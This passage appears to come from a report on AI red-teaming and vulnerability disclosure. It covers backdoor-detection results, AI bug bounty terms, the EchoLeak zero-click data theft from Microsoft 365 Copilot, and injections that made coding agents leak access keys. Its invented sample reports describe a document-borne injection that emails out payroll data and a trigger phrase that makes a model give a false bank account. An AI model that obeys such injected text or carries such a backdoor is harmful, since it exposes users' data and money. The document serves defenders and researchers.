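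NIST first scored detectors with a measure that severely penalised confident mistakes, and teams spent much of their effort adjusting their detectors' confidence scores. NIST later made ROC-AUC the main measure because it depends only on how a detector ranks the models.

Four teams reached a ROC-AUC of 1.0 in a 2024 round on large language models, where every backdoor was a fixed string that worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues describe a follow-up test of the same four detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors. Results varied greatly, and the worst detector did no better than guessing. Unreliable backdoors still matter because an attacker with many chances doesn't need one that works every time. Twelve models are a small sample, however, and in an earlier round on question answering, the typical detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05 on weaker backdoors.

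The programme produced two approaches to detection, weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in a model's weights, was fast and worked best on small models when clean models were available for comparison, but it was much less effective on larger models. Trigger inversion took more computing power and was arguably the most successful method in the competitive rounds, especially on larger models. Combining detectors from different teams worked better than combining several from one team, although the gains didn't always carry over to the holdout models.

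Detectors generalised poorly. A method that worked on images often failed on text. Even within one kind of model, many detectors were very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate used in training. Teams had tuned their detectors to each round, so a high score in one round is limited evidence that a detector will work on models from elsewhere.

Reese and colleagues conclude that organisations can reduce the threat but not eliminate it. Nobody has found a way to remove a backdoor with certainty. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved problem and describe traditional detection methods as "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for them. That seems too strong for triggers that are fixed strings, given the four perfect scores. It is more convincing for triggers based on abstract ideas or the course of a conversation, which these detectors weren't built to find. The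 programme left out speech models, agents and language models with more than about 7 billion parameters.

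## How are findings reported to the model's owner?

When a tool finds a working injection or a convincing backdoor trigger, someone has to report it to whoever can fix the problem. If the model's developer ran the tool, one team only has to tell another. An outside researcher usually reports the finding through a bug bounty, in which a company pays people who report flaws. If the backdoor is in a model that anyone can download, there may be nobody who can fix every copy.

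### Inside the company

When OpenAI's automated attacker finds a new kind of injection that works on the Atlas browser agent, OpenAI uses it to retrain the agent and improve its safeguards, including the safety instructions in the model's input. In training, OpenAI prioritizes the attacks that currently succeed. It also imitates the techniques of attacks seen in real use and feeds them into the same process.

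This route is short, and nobody has to negotiate over publication, but the public may never learn that the flaw existed. Security teams track software flaws by CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) identifiers, which are public reference numbers. OpenAI (2025) assigns these only to flaws that outsiders report. If GPT-Red found a flaw and OpenAI fixed it before any outsider noticed, the flaw would normally not get a CVE identifier.

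### Through a bug bounty

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all pay for reports of some injections. The table gives the main terms as of the dates shown.

| Company | Is injection in scope? | How severity is rated | Proof required | When the finder may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (March 2026) | Yes, if an outsider's text hijacks a user's agent and causes harm | Bugcrowd's standard ratings, which OpenAI may adjust (2024 terms) | The attack works at least 50% of the time | With OpenAI's permission, which it aims to give within 90 days (2024 terms) |
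| Anthropic (May 2026) | Not named in the terms | Not stated | Steps to reproduce the flaw and a working demonstration | After written confirmation from Anthropic |
| Google (October 2025) | Only if it causes a listed harm, such as changing a victim's account | By type of harm and importance of the product | Enough detail to reproduce the flaw | After reasonable notice and time for a fix (2024 statement) |
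| Microsoft (April 2026) | Yes, if it affects users other than the attacker | By harm, and by whether the victim has to click | The flaw works on the latest version | Under Microsoft's coordinated disclosure rules |

The terms for injections depend on whether someone other than the tester is harmed. Jailbreaks usually do not meet this condition. Brown and Jaycox (2024), in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, explain that a jailbreak typically affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. It is also hard to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same, and there may be infinitely many. OpenAI (2026) excludes jailbreaks from its public programme but runs private contests on particular harms. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that reliably gets detailed answers to many different questions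 about biological threats.

Google probably pays for the consequences of a prompt injection rather than for the injection itself, which would explain why press reports of its terms seem to contradict each other. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* says that prompt injections are out of scope, while heise online's *Google* says that an injection qualifies if it is invisible to the victim and changes their account. Reporting a way to change a victim's account or data through a flagship product, such as Search or the Gemini app, earns up to $20,000. Google wants people to use the product's feedback button for complaints about what a model writes, because the button also records the model version and context that the safety teams need (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we're securing the AI frontier*).

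Anthropic's main bounty covers only infrastructure and code, and reports about the content of a model's replies go to a separate address. Prompt injections that steal data now count as reportable, according to TechRadar's *Claude can be tricked into sending your private company data to hackers*. The article describes how the researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude to upload private data to his own account.

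Microsoft rates an injection as critical if it lets an attacker steal another user's data, or act with that user's privileges, without any action by the user. If the user has to click on something, the rating drops to important. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the consumer version of the Copilot assistant, pays up to $8,000 for a critical prompt injection and up to $30,000 for a critical code injection, in which the attacker gets a program to run their code.

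OpenAI's 50% rule makes reports easy to check. Five attempts with an attack that works half the time have a 97% chance of producing at least one success. If the attack works only 1% of the time, the company needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it work at least once. Brown and Jaycox write that when an attack fails, Google's staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong or the attack needs more tries. But OpenAI's rule excludes unreliable attacks that could do real damage if an attacker repeated them often enough.

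Testers also need to know that a company won't sue them. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research that follows its rules, but it alone decides who qualifies. The 2024 terms of OpenAI's security bounty extended similar protection to research on model behaviour, though such research earned no reward. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposed standard flaw reports for AI and legal protection for testers. The companies' promises provide some of that protection, but each applies only to that company's systems. The four programmes still have different reporting requirements.

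### EchoLeak, from report to fix

In January 2025, Aim Security found that an attacker could steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that works with an organisation's own information. The victim didn't have to click on anything. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles such reports.

Microsoft had a fix ready by April but delayed its release after its engineers found more vulnerabilities in May, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*. Information Security Buzz reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers that month, so customers had nothing to install. Aim kept the details private until 11 June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025).

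Microsoft published an advisory the same day under the identifier CVE-2025-32711. The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction* (2025) reports that the vulnerability's severity was 9.3 on the industry's ten-point scale and that there was no evidence anyone had exploited it.

The process took nearly five months, which Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss considered very long for a flaw of this kind. But if Aim had published after 90 days, Copilot would still have been vulnerable. The further flaws that turned up in May suggest that injections can take a long time to fix because blocking one way for data to leak may leave others open.

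### Which flaws get a CVE identifier?

A CVE record ties a flaw to a product and usually to a fix. EchoLeak fits this format because it affected one company's product and stopped working on a particular date. The GCVE database classifies it as an injection flaw in a service that runs only on the vendor's servers and links to Microsoft's advisory.

A model's general tendency to obey injected text is harder to record. Countless inputs can exploit it, the same input may work on one attempt and fail on the next, and retraining makes successful attacks rarer but doesn't eliminate them. OpenAI wrote in its 2024 terms that model safety issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Minutes* describe draft guidance on when flaws in AI systems, including prompt injections, should get identifiers. The working group that wrote the guidance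 found that most issues arise in the applications built on models, not in the models. An application's developer can close a route through which data leaks, even if the model remains vulnerable to injection.

Companies differ on which flaws should receive identifiers. OpenAI assigns them to important, exploitable flaws in software it distributes, but generally not to flaws on its own servers and never to jailbreaks. Under that policy, a flaw like EchoLeak would probably not have received an identifier.

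Some flaws that users could act on have also received no CVE identifier. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* describes injections that the researcher Aonan Guan found in three coding agents that work with GitHub, which Microsoft owns. The agents read titles and comments that outsiders could write, and Guan used these to steal passwords and access keys. Anthropic rated its flaw 9.4, higher than EchoLeak, but paid $100 and updated its documentation. GitHub first said it couldn't reproduce the attack, then paid $500. Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of the three companies published an advisory or assigned an identifier.

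Anthropic's $100 matches the amount its May 2026 terms set for reports that lead to a documentation change, so the small payment may reflect the type of fix more than the danger. The missing identifiers matter more, because people who still run old versions of the coding agents may need to update, and the tools that check their software for known flaws won't warn them. EchoLeak got a public record even though customers didn't need to do anything.

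Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI systems, keeps a catalogue of published attacks with its own identifiers. Its entry for Microsoft's backdoor research, *LLM Backdoor Trigger Reconstruction*, has the identifier LMVD-d49d7bb6, which Promptfoo states is not a CVE identifier. Promptfoo gives no severity rating and says that no independent reproduction is documented. The catalogue is useful for finding research, but an entry doesn't mean that a product needs fixing. This one lists models such as Phi-4-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, but Bullwinkel and colleagues planted the backdoors in their own copies, so the entry is no reason to suspect the versions that Microsoft and Meta released.

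### A backdoored model with no single owner

Suppose a company downloads a fine-tuned model from a public site, scans it and finds a trigger. The company could tell four parties, and each can do something different:

- The uploader can withdraw the model and check the training data, but may also be the attacker.
- The hosting site can remove the model or attach a warning, but it can't change copies that people have already downloaded.
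- The developer of the original model can check whether the backdoor was already there before fine-tuning. If it wasn't, the developer has nothing to repair.
- Users can stop running the model, go back to a clean version or block the trigger, but only if someone tells them.

The hosting site is usually the best first contact, because it can stop new downloads without knowing who planted the backdoor. The finder should be more careful with the uploader, who may have unknowingly trained on data that someone else poisoned, but who could also be responsible and might then delete evidence or publish the same model under another name. If the trigger also works on the base model, that model's developer becomes the most important contact, because every model built on it may have inherited the backdoor.

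The bounties offer little help here, because they pay for flaws in the companies' own products. Microsoft's severity ratings cover attacks that manipulate a model's response "without modifying the model itself" and attacks that extract information from it, but they have no category for a poisoned model. Microsoft removed "model manipulation" from its bounty award categories in September 2025. Its announcement of a backdoor scanner gives a contact address for cases involving potentially poisoned models. Microsoft also scans widely used models on its Foundry platform for malware, but that protects against malicious code in the model's files, and a backdoor in the weights contains none.

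The finder also has to decide who gets the trigger. Users need it to filter their inputs, but anyone who has it can activate the backdoor in every copy still running. A cautious finder might first publish only the model's name and the fingerprint of its files, which is enough for users to recognise and remove the model. The finder would then give the trigger only to those who need to confirm the finding.

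### What a useful report contains

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* lists the basic contents of a report on an ordinary security flaw: its type, severity and location, a summary with technical details, steps to reproduce it, a demonstration, the possible impact and a suggested fix. It also asks for any plans to publish. Microsoft asks for the conversation's identification number so its staff can find the exact exchange. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* says that OpenAI pays up to $7,500 for consistently reproducible, high-severity issues if the report recommends clear steps to fix them.

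A report on a model also has to give a success rate and the conditions under which it was measured, because one successful attempt may be hard to repeat. The table shows example reports for two invented cases.

| Field | Injection in an office assistant | Backdoor in a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | A shared document makes the assistant email a payroll file to an outsider | A customer-service model gives a false bank account when a phrase appears |
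| System | Deskmate 3.1, default settings, tested on 4 May | Heron-Support-7B, identified by the fingerprint of its weight files |
| Tester's access | Black-box, using two test accounts | White-box |
| How it is activated | Text in a document that the user asks the assistant to summarise | A three-word phrase in the customer's message |
| Result | File sent in 31 of 50 new sessions | False account in 47 of 50 replies |
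| Comparison | 0 of 50 with the injection removed | 0 of 50 without the phrase, and 0 of 50 with the phrase on the base model |
| Judge | Code that checks the outgoing mail | Exact match on the account number, checked by hand |
| Harm | Theft of another user's data, with no click needed | Customers could pay a criminal |
| Suggested action | Require confirmation before sending files outside the company | Suspend downloads, and advise users to return to the base model |
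| Attached separately | Attack text, session numbers and logs | Trigger, prompts and replies |
| Who has been told | The vendor | The hosting site and the base model's developer |
| Publication | After the fix | Model's name once the site has confirmed the finding; trigger withheld |

The injection report lists 31 successes in 50 attempts, or 62%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 48% to 74%. A vendor that repeats the test might therefore measure a rate just below its 50% threshold. Knowing the number of attempts, the vendor can tell that such a difference is no reason to doubt the report.

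The comparisons matter most for the backdoor, because without them the hosting site couldn't tell whether the phrase triggered the account number or the model often gave it out anyway. The base model's result suggests that the behavior came from fine-tuning, but it doesn't show that anyone intended it, so the report shouldn't accuse the uploader.

If the same injection works on several companies' products, Anthropic asks the finder to send each company a separate report. The success rate will probably differ between products, and each company needs to know the rate for its own.

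### When a tool finds thousands of attacks

An automated attacker can produce successful injections much faster than people can read them. At 15 minutes each, checking a thousand would take 250 hours. Many may be near-duplicates. If the attacker settled on one template, as RL-Hammer's often did, a thousand successes from one run could amount to a single finding.

Programmes for ordinary software flaws are already struggling with reports written with AI. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that the Internet Bug Bounty paused new submissions in 2026 because it had received too many. Google has changed its rewards for Android and Chrome to favour quality over volume, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). There were 27.9% more new CVE records early in 2026 than in the same period of 2025, according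 to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). The CVE Program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026) reports that people who handle these records said at a July conference that their workloads had risen sharply.

To manage the volume of reports, Anthropic's terms say it may close theoretical or mistaken ones from automated scanners, and that it expects the finder to check every flaw. The company pays only the first person to report a flaw, and it pays one bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause. Anthropic was also working on a general fix for ways around the permission prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent, and warned that it would probably close new reports as duplicates if that fix would cover them. Microsoft may also decline to pay for reports of an attack pattern while it investigates a broad fix.

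Grouping by cause works well for code, where two reports may lead to the same faulty line. For injections, the cause may be no more specific than the model's tendency to follow instructions. An owner can instead group attacks by what stops them. If a confirmation step before outgoing emails blocks 600 of a thousand attacks, those 600 can share one ticket, and the owner can group the rest by strategy. PIPETTE already breaks successful attacks into reusable components during training, and similar software could sort finished reports. Grouping by wording alone is less reliable, because an attacker can reword the same trick.

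Once the attacks are grouped, the owner can rank the groups by harm, how often they succeed and how easily an outsider could deliver them. A data-stealing injection that works through any incoming email should rank above one that needs access to a private folder, even if the second succeeds more often. The number of attacks in a group is a poor guide to priority, since it mostly reflects how long the attacker model kept repeating a trick.

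The people who run the tools can do some of this work before they send anything. The CVE Program asks AI companies that look for software flaws to help remove duplicates and assess whether a flaw is likely to matter in real use. In *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure*, Anthropic promises that a person will review reports of flaws its AI finds in other people's software, and that it will send them at a pace that suits the software's maintainers. A tester with a thousand injections could similarly send one confirmed example from each group and offer the rest on request.

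### Should testers publish their attacks and tools?

The case for publishing a flaw is strongest when users can do something about it. Guan complains that people running old versions of the coding agents may never learn that they are exposed. Publication also puts pressure on slow vendors and lets other researchers check a company's claims. Google accepts publication in principle. Brown and Jaycox write that "we buy bugs, not silence", although a finder who doesn't give Google time to fix the flaw loses the reward.

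The main argument against publication is that an injection may keep working after the vendor has responded. Retraining a model only makes the attack less likely to succeed, whereas a software update can fix a faulty line of code for everyone who installs it. The same text may also work on other companies' models, as many of the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 in the Gray Swan competition did. Anthropic takes the strictest position on jailbreaks. People who join its jailbreak programme must sign a non-disclosure agreement and need its consent to publish even the jailbreaks it has resolved. This protects the model's users but prevents outsiders from checking whether the fixes work.

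EchoLeak was a flaw in one product with a definite fix, so waiting for the fix before publishing worked well. When no complete fix exists, a tester can still publish the type of attack, the affected versions and the success rates, while keeping the exact attack text private. Users then learn of the risk, but attackers still have to find text that works.

The code for RL-Hammer is public, as Promptfoo's *RL-Hammer Autonomous Jailbreak* notes, while OpenAI keeps GPT-Red private. Keeping a tool private does less to delay copying when its method is already published, as with the curriculum attacker and AutoPI. The case for secrecy is stronger for GPT-Red because few outsiders could afford to reproduce its training. OpenAI could still let independent testers run it on other companies' models, with those companies' consent, and send the companies the results privately.
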